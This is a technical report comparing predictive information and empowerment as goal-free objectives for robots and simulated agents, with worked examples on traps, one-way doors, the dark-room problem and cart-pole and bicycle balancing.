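# Whether agents that maximize predictive information avoid traps and keep their options open

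## What the two quantities measure and what counts as a trap

Researchers in robotics and artificial life often want an agent, such as a robot or a simulated creature, to behave sensibly before anyone has given it a task. One approach is to give it a goal-free objective, which is a number that the agent computes from its own sensors and actions and tries to maximize. Predictive information (PI) and empowerment are two such objectives. PI is high when an agent's past sensor readings carry a lot of information about its future ones. Empowerment is high when the agent's actions could make a large and reliable difference to its later readings.

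Predictive information (PI) and empowerment both come from information theory, and both can get a simulated robot moving without external reward, but they may lead it to different places. An agent that maximizes empowerment heads for states with many options, which tends to keep it away from dead ends and death. It is less clear what an agent that maximizes PI does at a door it can't go back through. Much depends on the exact definitions and on how a designer turns the quantity into a rule for acting.

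### The sensorimotor loop

An agent's sensor readings guide its actions, the actions change the world, and the world changes the readings. *Higher coordination with less control* (Zahedi, Ay and Der, 2009) describes this cycle with four variables at each time step: the state of the world $W_t$, the sensor reading $S_t$, the agent's memory $M_t$ and its action $A_t$. The reading depends only on the world. Each new reading updates the memory, the action depends on the memory, and the next state of the world depends on the current state and the action. The agent's body counts as part of the world, so a robot can measure its wheel speed only through a wheel sensor.

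The agent never has direct access to $W_t$, so it matters which variables an objective uses. *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward* (Zahedi, Martius and Ay, 2013) calls an objective intrinsic if it uses only the readings, the actions and the internal state of the controller. An extrinsic objective may use anything, including distances that only the experimenter can measure. PI is intrinsic. Empowerment is intrinsic with a qualification, because its usual form assigns a value to each state of the world, and an agent with limited sensors has to estimate that value from its own model. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) warns that a poor model skews the estimate. For example, if the model omits a pit, the pit does not lower the estimate.

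### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, is the uncertainty about its value, in bits, before it is observed. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair die has $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

Conditional entropy, $H(X \mid Y)$, is the average uncertainty about $X$ for someone who knows $Y$. If a player learns that the die shows an even number, three faces are still possible, so the remaining uncertainty is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

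Mutual information is the difference $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$. Knowing whether a die roll is odd or even therefore gives 1 bit of information about the face. Mutual information is symmetric, so the face also gives 1 bit of information about whether the roll is odd or even.

### Predictive information

PI is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future of the sensor stream, $I(S_{\text{past}}; S_{\text{future}})$. Older work on complexity knows the same quantity as excess entropy or effective measure complexity. No robot can sample its entire past and future, so nearly all the robotic work uses one-step PI, which compares only neighbouring readings:

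$$I(S_t; S_{t+1}) = H(S_{t+1}) - H(S_{t+1} \mid S_t).$$

Zahedi, Martius and Ay call the two terms diversity and compliance. To score well, the agent must produce varied readings, each of which makes the next one predictable. If a sensor reads a die that always shows four, the readings never vary and one-step PI is zero. If someone throws the die at every step, the readings vary as much as they can, but none helps predict the next, so one-step PI is 2.58 bits minus 2.58 bits, which is again zero. If the die turns through its six faces in a fixed order, one-step PI is the full 2.58 bits. In *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2020) make the same point about a real robot, whose score drops when its input is either monotonous or unstructured.

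One-step PI equals full PI only if the latest reading contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future (the Markov assumption). Real robots rarely satisfy this assumption. For example, suppose two coin tosses set the first two readings, which then repeat in order forever. Over many such runs, neighbouring readings are independent, so one-step PI is zero, but the past completely determines the future, so full PI is 2 bits. Zahedi, Ay and Der concede that their one-step value will not come close to full PI in an embodied system. They use it because it had worked in earlier experiments.

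### Empowerment

Channel capacity comes from telecommunications, where a sender puts signals into a line, noise garbles some of them, and a receiver reads what comes out. How much information gets through depends partly on which signals the sender chooses, since noise makes some easier to confuse than others. The capacity is the most information that could get through per use of the line with the best choice of signals. It is a property of the line, whatever signals are actually sent.

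For empowerment, the sender is the agent now, the receiver is the same agent's sensors $n$ steps later, and the world is the line between them:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s_t) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s_t).$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $p(a^n)$ is a probability distribution over such sequences, and $s_t$ is the agent's starting state. In the standard version, the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance and does not adjust it in response to sensor readings along the way.

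Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, reads the formula as a combination of variety and control, which fits the phrase "keep their options open". Variety alone is not enough. If an agent can only press a button that rolls a die, it may see six different readings, but it cannot influence which one comes up, so its empowerment is zero. If it has six buttons that each set the die to a different face, its empowerment is 2.58 bits.

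In a world without chance, $n$-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in $n$ steps. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates this result, which goes back to Salge and colleagues. On an open grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, one-step empowerment is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. In a corner, the agent can reach only three squares, so its one-step empowerment drops to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. States that the sensors cannot distinguish count as one. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) shows that counting sensor readings gives the same answer as counting states only if the sensors distinguish all the relevant end states.

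The designer chooses $n$, which *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes as the foresight of the measure. On a uniform grid, empowerment grows only slowly with $n$, but it jumps when something new, such as an object the agent can push, comes within reach. Likewise, a loss of options that begins $n+1$ steps away does not affect empowerment.

### What the agent could do and what it does

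Both formulas take the variety of future readings and subtract the part that remains uncertain, given the previous reading for PI and the agent's own actions for empowerment. The larger difference is that empowerment takes a maximum over the ways the agent could choose its actions. Klyubin and colleagues explain this by imagining the agent with its controller removed, leaving an "empty shell" to study. Empowerment values each state by what the agent could do there, whatever it actually does, while PI scores the sensor stream that a particular way of behaving produces.

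In the example of the die with six buttons, the agent's one-step empowerment is 2.58 bits whether it leaves the die on four, presses buttons at random or steps through the faces in order. Its one-step PI is zero in the first two cases and 2.58 bits in the third. If the buttons are disconnected and clockwork turns the die through its faces in order, empowerment falls to zero because the agent's actions no longer affect the die, but PI is still 2.58 bits.

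This last case is the reason to doubt that PI protects an agent's options. An agent with no influence over anything can still have maximal PI if what it observes is varied and regular. However, most robots in these experiments have to move to get varied observations, so a robot that cannot move scores badly on both measures. *Prediction and Empowerment*, a recent theoretical paper, also ties prediction to control. It considers an agent that wants to remove all its uncertainty about some hidden fact, in a world where clean measurements are possible only from certain states. If the world does not drift into those states by itself, the agent can succeed only if it has nonzero empowerment over them. This result does not cover an agent watching clockwork, which shows its regular pattern whether or not the agent acts.

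The difference also affects how one builds an agent. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent cannot literally maximize a capacity through its behavior, because a capacity is already a maximum. An "empowerment maximizer" instead goes to states where the capacity is high. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018), the agent picks its next few actions to maximize its expected empowerment after them. Its look-ahead, the number of future steps whose consequences it takes into account when it acts, includes both those actions and the further steps that the empowerment calculation spans.

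### Three ways to run predictive information as a drive

PI comes with no such standard recipe, and the versions in use differ widely in look-ahead.

One version treats PI as a long-run average and increases it by adjusting the policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each action after each reading. In Zahedi, Ay and Der's method, the robot counts how often each reading occurs, learns which readings tend to follow which actions, and shifts its policy slightly at every step. An action becomes more likely if it tends to produce readings that are more common after the current reading than in general.

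In principle, a long-run average has no time horizon. If a change of policy sent the robot into a pit permanently, every reading from the pit would enter the average. A new policy takes the robot to different places and so changes how often each reading occurs, but the learning rule's gradient ignores this dependence, according to the appendix to the 2009 paper. The rule therefore accounts only for an action's effect on the next reading, a look-ahead of one step.

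Zahedi, Martius and Ay used a different procedure in 2013. They let the agent run for a whole episode (2,000 steps in one task), then computed PI from the recorded readings and added it to an ordinary reward. They compared pairs of slightly altered controllers by this total and moved toward the better one. This procedure counts consequences as late as the end of the episode, but the agent learns of them only afterwards. A fatal mistake ends only one episode because the agent can start again, which an agent with a single life could not do.

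Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, argue that a long-run average is the wrong target for a robot whose behaviour keeps changing. Their time-local PI (TiPI) is one-step PI within a short moving window:

$$I(S_t; S_{t-1} \mid s_{t-\tau}).$$

The window starts $\tau$ steps in the past, at the state the agent was actually in. At each step, the agent adjusts its controller slightly in the direction that increases the score. The score is always zero when $\tau = 1$, so the shortest useful window is $\tau = 2$, which Martius and colleagues use in their robots.

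Starting from a known state can change the score a lot. The die that turns in strict order has a long-run PI of 2.58 bits, but its score is zero in a window that starts from a known face, because the next faces are certain. TiPI therefore needs some noise, and in practice maximizing it means making the loop amplify small disturbances. The agent doesn't compare future courses of action, so it has practically no look-ahead. Scheunemann and colleagues, who ran TiPI with a two-step window on a small rolling robot, point out that a sensor for the robot's position in the room is of little use, because position hardly changes in two steps. They prefer sensors for speed and acceleration. With those sensors, a trap affects the score mainly by changing how the robot moves.

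Biehl and colleagues turn PI into a score for plans. Given a candidate sequence of actions $\hat a$, the agent uses its model to predict the next $k$ readings and the $k$ readings after those, and computes

$$I(S_{t:t+k-1};\, S_{t+k:t+2k-1} \mid \hat a).$$

It can then choose the sequence with the highest score. This is real look-ahead over $2k$ steps, and of the three approaches it is best able to keep an agent out of a trap it has never visited. But the computation required grows exponentially with the horizon, so $k$ has to stay small.

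If the world has no randomness and the agent knows it completely, every plan scores zero on predictive information, including a plan to walk into a pit. Each plan fixes every reading in advance, so the two blocks of readings have no uncertainty to share. Scores differ only where the world is random or the agent is unsure how it works. Empowerment does not have this problem, because the variation in readings comes from the agent's freedom to choose its actions.

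### Traps, escape and avoidance

A trap is a set of states that is hard or impossible to leave. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, has a stricter definition. *TW-CRL* (2025) defines a trap state as one from which every action leads to another trap state, and excludes goal states. Its example is a robot that pushes an object off a table and can no longer finish its job. Without the exclusion of goal states, the entire world would count as a trap, because no action leads out of the world. An agent without goals cannot use this exclusion, so its traps have to be parts of the world that cut the agent off from the rest. How bad a trap is then depends on what the agent loses by entering it.

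A state is irreversible if no sequence of actions can take the agent from it back to where it was before. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) defines a strongly connected world as one where, for any two states, some policy has a nonzero chance of getting the agent from one to the other. A single one-way door breaks this condition, but it isn't necessarily harmful, since it may lead from a cupboard into a garden. A trap can also be reversible. A robot in a steep pit may be able to get out with a well-timed run-up and still spend most of its time at the bottom.

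Escape means leaving a trap after entering it, and avoidance means not entering it. They require different abilities. An agent with no look-ahead may escape from a pit if its drive keeps it trying new movements. To avoid the pit, the agent needs something that makes the pit influence its choice while it is still outside, either enough look-ahead to reach past the entrance or some advance warning. An agent can't escape an irreversible trap, so the ability to avoid it is the only one that helps.

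An agent cannot learn to avoid a trap by trial and error if its first mistake is irreversible. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states this in terms of regret, the amount by which a learner falls short of the best possible policy. In a world that may contain traps, no learner can guarantee that its regret will grow more slowly than the time it has been running, unless it has prior knowledge of the world or somebody to ask. The result concerns agents with rewards, but the same reasoning applies to a goal-free agent that has to learn its model by acting.

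### Zero empowerment and death

Death is the limiting case of a trap. Salge and colleagues write that having no empowerment is equivalent to being dead, and that maximizing empowerment therefore gives an agent a natural aversion to death. Death does imply zero empowerment because, as *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) points out, every action in a terminal state has the same result. The paper adds that an empowered agent should also avoid sequences of events that gradually reduce its options.

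The reverse implication, from zero empowerment to death, is weaker. The agent in front of the clockwork die has zero empowerment but continues to sense. A robot that is stuck for ten steps has zero five-step empowerment but may have high twenty-step empowerment. An agent can also compute zero because it doesn't know which situation it is in. Suppose one button sets a coin to heads and another sets it to tails, but the buttons are swapped in the room next door. An agent that knows which room it is in has 1 bit of empowerment. An agent that sees only the coin and thinks the rooms equally likely computes zero, though it has full control in both. The equivalence is therefore best taken as a statement about how the drive ranks states, with no state below death and paralysis ranked equal to it.

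Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a complement to PI and similar drives. In their account, those drives serve to make an agent explore, while empowerment identifies the states worth being in once the agent knows how its surroundings respond. This division is sensible, but an exploring agent may well meet its first trap before it has that knowledge.

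## A small world with one-way doors, worked in numbers

An exploring agent may fall into a trap only because it doesn't know what is behind a door. To see where each drive leads by itself, suppose the agent knows its whole world, including what is behind every door, so that if it enters a trap, ignorance can't be the reason.

The example below was constructed for this report, not taken from a published experiment. Its numbers follow directly from the definitions of predictive information (PI) and empowerment.

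### The open room

The world starts as one room with four states, numbered 1 to 4, each with its own sensor reading. The agent has four actions. Action 3, for instance, takes it to state 3 from anywhere in the room, including from state 3 itself, and no action fails. The agent chooses each action using only its current reading. The Markov assumption therefore holds, and one-step PI equals full PI.

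With four readings, the variety term $H(S_{t+1})$ is at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and PI can't exceed the variety. The agent reaches a PI of 2 bits by repeating the fixed tour 1-2-3-4, because all four readings are then equally common and each one determines the next. If it moves at random, the variety is still 2 bits, but the unpredictability is also 2 bits, so PI is 0. One-step empowerment is 2 bits in every state whatever the agent does, since its four actions lead to four different readings.

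The two maxima agree because the next state in this room depends only on the action. The current reading can therefore affect the next one only through the agent's choice of action, so the information passed between readings can't exceed what an action can carry, which is the empowerment. An agent can get more PI than this only in a world that has some motion of its own.

### Three rooms behind doors

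We now add a one-way door next to state 4. In that state, a fifth action takes the agent through the door for good. Its actions then have no effect, and every reading is one that never occurs outside. We consider three versions of the room behind the door separately. The silent room shows one reading forever. The noise room shows one of eight readings at random at every step. The cycle room repeats eight readings in a fixed order.

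| Where the agent is and what it does | Variety (bits) | Unpredictability (bits) | PI (bits) | One-step empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, fixed tour | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Open room, random moves | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Open room, staying in one state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Silent room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise room | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle room | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

(The empowerment of the open room is for a state away from the door.)

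The first agent maximizes long-run average PI. If its policy uses the door even rarely, the agent eventually goes through and stays there, so the average depends only on what happens behind the door. If the door leads to the silent room or the noise room, the average is 0, and the agent does better to keep touring the open room for 2 bits. If it leads to the cycle room, the average is 3 bits, so the agent goes in, even though it can never influence anything again.

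An agent that always moves to the next state with the highest empowerment stays out of all three rooms, because each has an empowerment of 0 bits and the open room has at least 2.

The PI maximizer's good behaviour at the first two doors depends heavily on measuring PI over the long run. An agent that always tours the open room has a long-run PI of 2 bits, but any nonzero probability of taking the door to the silent room reduces this to 0, because the agent eventually goes through. Suppose it takes the door once in every thousand visits to state 4. It visits state 4 once every four steps, so it stays in the open room for about 4,000 steps on average, and during that time it measures almost exactly 2 bits. A learner that estimates PI from its own recent readings therefore gets no warning that its long-run PI is 0.

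If the room behind the door instead had eight states and the agent could move freely among them, the best PI and the empowerment there would both be 3 bits, and both agents would go in. This room and the cycle room have the same best PI but different empowerment.

### Waiting on the doorstep

A door adds an option in state 4, where the agent has five actions that lead to five different readings. Its one-step empowerment there is therefore $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, compared with 2 bits elsewhere in the room. The value is the same with any of the three doors, even the one to the noise room, because the agent can tell from any of that room's eight readings that it has gone through. If all three doors opened off state 4 at once, its empowerment there would be $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits.

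The empowerment maximizer therefore walks to state 4 and stays there, next to the trap. It keeps its options open but uses none of them, so its readings never change and its PI is 0, the same as it would be in the silent room.

A longer horizon can make the doorstep even more attractive to the agent. With the cycle room behind the door, an agent that plans eight steps ahead can choose which of the eight readings it will see at the end by timing its entry. Together with the four states of the open room, this makes twelve possible outcomes, or $\log_2 12 \approx 3.58$ bits of control. The agent would lose all of that control by entering, so it stays outside.

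Staying next to a trap is safe only if the agent can't fall in by accident. Suppose that whatever the agent tries to do at state 4, it has a 1% chance of slipping into the silent room. One-step empowerment there drops only from 2.32 to about 2.26 bits, which is still more than the 2 bits available elsewhere. The agent therefore stays at state 4, and it falls in after about 100 steps on average.

Looking one more step ahead is enough to prevent this. Over two steps, an agent in state 1, 2 or 3 can reliably reach any of the five outcomes, because it can put off entering state 4 until it needs to. This gives it a two-step empowerment of 2.32 bits. An agent already in state 4 has only 2.26 bits, because it risks slipping on its way to anything else. An agent that uses two-step empowerment therefore avoids state 4. The long-run PI maximizer also avoids it, because any policy that keeps returning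 there eventually scores 0. It cycles through the other three states instead, which gives $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

### A larger room with unreliable actions

The PI maximizer may choose the cycle room only because the open room is small, with four states against the cycle's eight readings. If the open room had 16 states and actions were reliable, touring them would yield 4 bits, and the PI maximizer would not choose the cycle, which yields 3.

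Now let each action succeed only half the time and otherwise drop the agent at random on any of the 16 states, possibly the one it wanted. The agent then reaches its target with probability $1/2 + 1/32 = 17/32$ and each of the other 15 states with probability $1/32$. The uncertainty about where it will land is

$$-\tfrac{17}{32}\log_2\tfrac{17}{32} + 15\cdot\tfrac{1}{32}\cdot 5 \approx 2.83 \text{ bits},$$

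so the highest one-step PI is $4 - 2.83 \approx 1.17$ bits, and one-step empowerment is the same. (The agent doesn't even have to attempt a tour. If it always tries to stay where it is, its failures carry it around the room and it also scores 1.17 bits.)

The cycle room is now the better choice for the PI maximizer by a wide margin, even though the open room has twice as many states as the cycle has readings. The agent would choose even a cycle of three readings, worth 1.58 bits, over the open room. For the 16-state room to match the cycle of eight, actions would have to succeed about 87% of the time. Noise in the agent's own actions therefore makes a trap more attractive to it.

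The general condition is that a long-run PI maximizer enters a trap if the best PI it can get inside is higher than the best it can get by staying out. Whether it can influence anything inside doesn't matter. For a cycle of $L$ readings and an open room of $m$ equally accessible states, the condition is

$$\log_2 L > \log_2 m - N,$$

where $N$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about where an action will land. The agent that moves to the most empowered next state has a different test, which is whether its empowerment just inside the door is higher than in the states it could move to instead.

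This condition applies to one-step PI, or to an agent without memory. Full PI gives a different result if the agent can count its steps. Suppose it returns to the four-state room, spends eight steps in state 1 and one step in state 2, and repeats this pattern forever. Its past states show where it is in the nine-step pattern, which determines its future states, so full PI is $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, more than in the cycle room. One-step PI for the same behaviour is only 0.02 bits, because a single reading of state 1 hardly helps to predict the next state. Full PI grows without limit as the pattern gets longer. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby showed more generally, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, that the information between past and future can keep growing as the observer watches for longer. A PI maximizer with a good memory would have a reason to stay out of the cycle room,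 though a strange one, since it could keep raising its PI by moving between two states in an ever longer pattern. Robots in practice use one-step PI, which is close to zero for such patterns.

### One run and many runs

So far, each score has come from a single endless run. An experimenter could instead start the agent many times and pool the readings, which can change the answer completely.

Suppose there are $k$ silent rooms, each with its own reading, and the agent enters one at random at the start. Within any one run the reading never changes, so PI is 0. But the reading varies across runs, and the first reading in each run predicts all the later ones, so PI computed from the pooled readings is $\log_2 k$ bits. With eight silent rooms that is 3 bits, the same as for the cycle room.

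A process is ergodic if a single sufficiently long run is enough to estimate all its statistics. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) notes that full PI equals its average over time for stationary ergodic processes. An irreversible choice between rooms breaks ergodicity, because a run that ends in one silent room contains no data from the others.

Crutchfield (2025), in *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, gives a formula for such cases. He considers processes that settle at random into one of several components, where component $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ and full PI $\mathbf{E}_i$. The full PI of the mixture satisfies

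$$\mathbf{E} \le H[\pi] + \sum_i \pi_i \mathbf{E}_i.$$

The two sides are equal if the components never produce the same sequences, which holds when every room has its own readings. The term $H[\pi]$ is the uncertainty about which component a run will end up in, and no single run contains it. Crutchfield's simplest case is a coin that shows either heads forever or tails forever, each with probability one half. Each component has a PI of 0, and the mixture has a PI of 1 bit, all from $H[\pi]$. This is the silent-rooms example with $k = 2$. His mixture of a constant sequence and a fair coin also has a PI of 1 bit, although each component has a PI of 0.

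Crutchfield and Marzen (2015) studied processes of this kind earlier in *Signatures of Infinity* and connected them with the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. The effect also has no upper limit. *Mixing, Ergodic, and Nonergodic Processes with Rapidly Growing Information between Blocks* (2011) cites a theorem that PI is infinite whenever the uncertainty about the component is infinite.

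Rewarding pooled PI can produce a policy the designer doesn't want. Suppose each run ends either in the four-state room, where the tour is worth 2 bits, or in a single silent room worth 0. If a fraction $w$ of the runs ends in the silent room, the score is $h(w) + 2(1-w)$, where $h(w)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $w$. The score is highest, at 2.32 bits, when $w = 1/5$, so the best policy by this measure sends one run in five into the silent room.

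The same arithmetic applies within a single run of limited length. If the score comes from a whole episode of 2,000 steps, as in one of Zahedi, Martius and Ay's tasks, an agent with a clock would do best in this world by touring the open room for 1,600 steps and spending the last 400 in the silent room. This is because the silent room adds a fifth reading to the record. If the agent enters the silent room at a random moment instead, it scores 1.72 bits on average, less than the 2 bits it would get by never entering.

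Biehl and colleagues also score plans by averaging over many runs, but the runs are imaginary and cover all the futures that the agent thinks possible. In the 16-state room with unreliable actions, every plan that stays in the room scores 0 because the plan fixes the actions in advance, so each landing is independent of the one before.

Now suppose the agent is next to a door that leads to the silent room half the time and otherwise drops the agent at a random place in the open room. A plan to try this door scores 1 bit, because the first reading and the later ones all show whether the agent is trapped. The agent therefore prefers a 50% chance of permanent silence to staying where it is. If the door led to the cycle room instead, with a random point of entry, the plan would score 2.5 bits. A plan-based PI maximizer can therefore enter even the kind of trap that a long-run PI maximizer avoids.

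### The dark-room objection

The silent room resembles a well-known example from debates about the brain. Predictive processing theories hold that the brain's main aim is to keep its prediction errors small. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle extends this idea to living things in general, which he says survive by avoiding surprise, meaning improbable sensory input. Critics reply that an animal with this aim ought to find a dark, quiet room and never leave it.

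*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the problem as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, presents it as a dilemma. If an agent measures surprise by how often it has received each kind of raw sensory data, it does best to block out its senses or go to the least stimulating place it can find. If surprise depends instead on how the agent interprets the world, and any interpretation will do, the dark room is no longer a problem, but the theory becomes true by definition.

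Friston, the physicist, chooses the second option. A dark room minimizes $H(s)$, the entropy of the sensory input alone, but the principle concerns $H(s \mid m)$, the average surprise relative to the agent's model $m$. Animals that evolved in rich surroundings expect them, so they find a dark room surprising and leave, while cave-dwelling animals stay because they evolved to expect caves. Friston admits that this is a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* goes further and treats the whole problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

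This reply works, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants a goal-free objective. In the four-state world, an agent will avoid the silent room if its model describes it as touring the open room, and will enter the silent room if its model describes it as sitting there. Evolution supplied the model for animals, but a robot's designer would have to supply the robot's, and would then be specifying which states the robot should occupy.

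Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), make a similar argument against predictive processing as a theory of everything the mind does. They argue that an agent that cares only about prediction has no reason to leave a dark room when it gets hungry, because hunger there is easy to predict. They accept that an agent which predicts "I don't linger in dark rooms" would leave. But such self-predictions, they say, could explain any behaviour, much as the behaviourist B. F. Skinner could explain any activity by calling it self-reinforcing.

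Two replies followed in the same journal. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer that organisms have innate high confidence in some predictions, such as those about their bodily needs, and act to make them come true. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond with a "Homeostatic Room", which adds a thermostat and a drip with the right nutrients. Every bodily prediction comes true there, yet a person would still want to leave. If the optimism also covers hikes and friends, they say, it has become a relabeled list of desires.

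Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that wants to minimize surprise over a long future should reduce its uncertainty about the world now, even if that means more surprise in the short term. In their version of the theory, the agent minimizes an expected free energy that includes a reward for information gain, and this reward leads it to leave the dark room. Sun and Firestone object that the reply never specifies how long the future is. They add that people replay favourite songs and go on last trips when terminally ill, though doing so improves their predictions little.

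Curiosity protects an agent only while it has something left to learn, unless a designer adds preferences about what it should observe. This further limit on the reply from curiosity matters more for artificial agents. Biehl and colleagues write the intrinsic part of expected free energy as the information gain about how the world works minus the uncertainty of the readings given the state of the world. An agent that already knows its world has no information to gain, so the first term is 0. If every state also has its own fixed reading, the second term is 0. The open room, the silent room and the cycle room then all score 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

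The exact formula also affects what an agent seeks. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an artificial agent of this kind. If the agent minimized expected free energy in the usual way while exploring, it would seek the lowest information gain and stay where it expects the least surprise. To prevent this, the paper changes a scaling parameter in the rule for choosing actions.

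### What the variety term adds

PI deals with the dark room problem without a model of what the agent should expect. An agent that minimizes only the unpredictability $H(S_{t+1} \mid S_t)$ can reach 0 bits by touring the open room, staying in one state, or living in the silent room or the cycle room. PI also rewards variety, which the silent room lacks, so a long-run PI maximizer stays out of it. Nor will it sit still in an ordinary dark room that it could leave at any time, which is the case critics of predictive processing have in mind.

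Salge and colleagues describe the same advantage, that PI keeps an agent's behaviour rich without any addition to the drive. Earlier drives rewarded predictability alone, so agents tended to settle in stable, easily predictable surroundings, and designers had to add something to prevent this.

However, as with the clockwork die, the variety term doesn't depend on what causes the readings. Sun and Firestone countered the appeal to bodily needs by stocking the dark room with whatever the body needs. The cycle room poses the same problem for PI, since a machine inside supplies all the variety that PI rewards. Requiring more variety or better prediction would only make the loop longer or more regular. To keep the agent out of the room, the objective has to include the effect of the agent's own actions, as empowerment does.

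## The pole on a cart, where the two drives pull apart

In the cycle room, the agent could get varied readings just by watching a machine. With a pole on a cart, only gravity and the agent's pushes on the cart move the pole, so an agent that maximizes predictive information (PI) has to produce the variety itself. It still behaves quite differently from an agent that maximizes empowerment.

The cart rolls along a straight, level track, and a hinge joins the bottom of a stiff pole to the top of the cart. The agent can only push the cart left or right. Control engineers use this system as a standard test problem, usually trying to keep the pole near vertical. A vertical pole is in an unstable equilibrium. It can stand there, but any small lean grows unless the agent moves the cart back underneath it.

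A pole balanced on a cart is a natural test of trap avoidance because it falls without being pushed and may be impossible to raise again. Whether a fallen pole is a trap depends on the experimenter's choice of physics. In the model that Klyubin and colleagues used in 2008, the pole lands on the cart at 90 degrees and stops. Their equation of motion multiplies the force of the push by the cosine of the pole's angle, which is zero at 90 degrees, so even the strongest push can't lift the pole, and the fall is irreversible. In other versions, the pole can swing below the cart, and an agent can raise it again by rocking the cart back and forth.

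In the 2008 model the trap closes well before the pole lands. The strongest push is 10 N, the cart weighs 1 kg and the pole 0.1 kg. For a pole at rest, the push just balances gravity at the angle $\theta$ where

$$\tan\theta = \frac{10}{1.1 \times 9.81} \approx 0.93,$$

which is about 43 degrees. A pole at rest that leans further than this will fall whatever the agent does. An agent has to respond to the danger while the pole is still in the air and still within reach of a correction.

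### Balancing without being told to

Klyubin and colleagues gave their agent two actions, a 10 N push to the left or to the right, each lasting 0.06 seconds. They computed empowerment over sequences of ten actions, so the agent had $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sequences, each lasting 0.6 seconds. At the end of a sequence the agent read only the pole's angle, sorted into 101 equal bins, which limits empowerment to $\log_2 101 \approx 6.66$ bits. Small differences at the start can grow large in this system, so they ran each sequence from 625 almost identical starting states. This blurred the outcomes slightly, so that empowerment didn't count differences too fine for the agent to produce reliably.

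For a pole that starts at rest, empowerment is highest when the pole is vertical. Past a critical angle it drops abruptly to zero, because every sequence of pushes ends with the pole lying on the cart. This angle is somewhat larger than the one at which the pole can no longer be kept from falling. A pole at rest at 44 degrees will fall whatever the agent does, but if the agent pushes the right way, the pole takes longer than 0.6 seconds to land. Ten-step empowerment is therefore still above zero, because the agent's pushes affect the pole's angle at the end of the sequence.

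If the pole can start with some speed, empowerment is highest when the pole leans to one side while swinging quickly toward the vertical. From there the agent can reach a slightly larger variety of final angles, which adds 0.07 bits. But the agent can't get into these states through its own pushes, so an experimenter has to set them up. Their advantage also disappears if a motor turns the pole at its base instead of a cart moving it.

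Klyubin and colleagues used a greedy controller to turn empowerment into behaviour. At each step, it works out which state each of the two pushes would lead to, computes the ten-step empowerment of both states and chooses the push that leads to the higher value. It therefore looks ahead eleven steps, or about two thirds of a second. This controller balances the pole, although the calculation has no term for balancing or the vertical. The off-centre states don't interfere, because the controller compares only states it can reach.

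This is avoidance in the full sense, because the possibility of dropping the pole affects the agent's choice before it has ever done so. The agent can do this only because it has an exact model of the system. Klyubin and colleagues say that most of their experiments needed a model that let them return to the same situation and try different actions, which they consider a disadvantage compared with drives that work on an agent's live sensor stream.

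The agent's options also depend on which sensor the designer chooses. Here they are pole angles, because the agent senses only the pole's angle. If it sensed only the cart's position, its options would be cart positions, and the pole would probably matter little because it weighs a tenth as much as the cart and hardly affects where the cart can go.

### Pendulums, a bicycle and a gymnast

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, extended the method to continuous states. Without noise, every action sequence leads to its own slightly different state, so empowerment is at the same maximum everywhere. They added random noise to the outcomes so that only differences larger than the noise count as options.

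Their first system was a pendulum with a motor at its pivot and no cart. The pendulum starts hanging straight down, and the motor is too weak to lift it in one movement. An agent that greedily maximized three-step empowerment swung the pendulum back and forth until it reached the top, then held it there. Its path was close to that of an optimal controller whose explicit goal was to get the pendulum upright as fast as possible. The hanging position is only a mild trap because the agent can leave it, but leaving takes several swings and the agent looks only 0.6 seconds ahead. It succeeds because each swing brings it to states with somewhat higher empowerment.

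Jung and colleagues ran a stricter test on a simulated bicycle, which they counted as fallen once it leaned more than 12 degrees. After that, no action had any effect, so empowerment was zero. Three-step empowerment kept the bicycle upright for the full 20 seconds from a wide range of starting leans and speeds. In many of the failures, no rider could have prevented the fall. One failure near the limit of recovery came from sampling error in the empowerment estimate and went away when they used more samples.

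They also tested an acrobot, a two-link robot that resembles a gymnast on a high bar and has a motor only at the hips. With five-step empowerment, it swung up into a handstand and stayed there. Besides full force in either direction, they had given the agent a ready-made "balance" action that works near the handstand, which makes the result a little less impressive.

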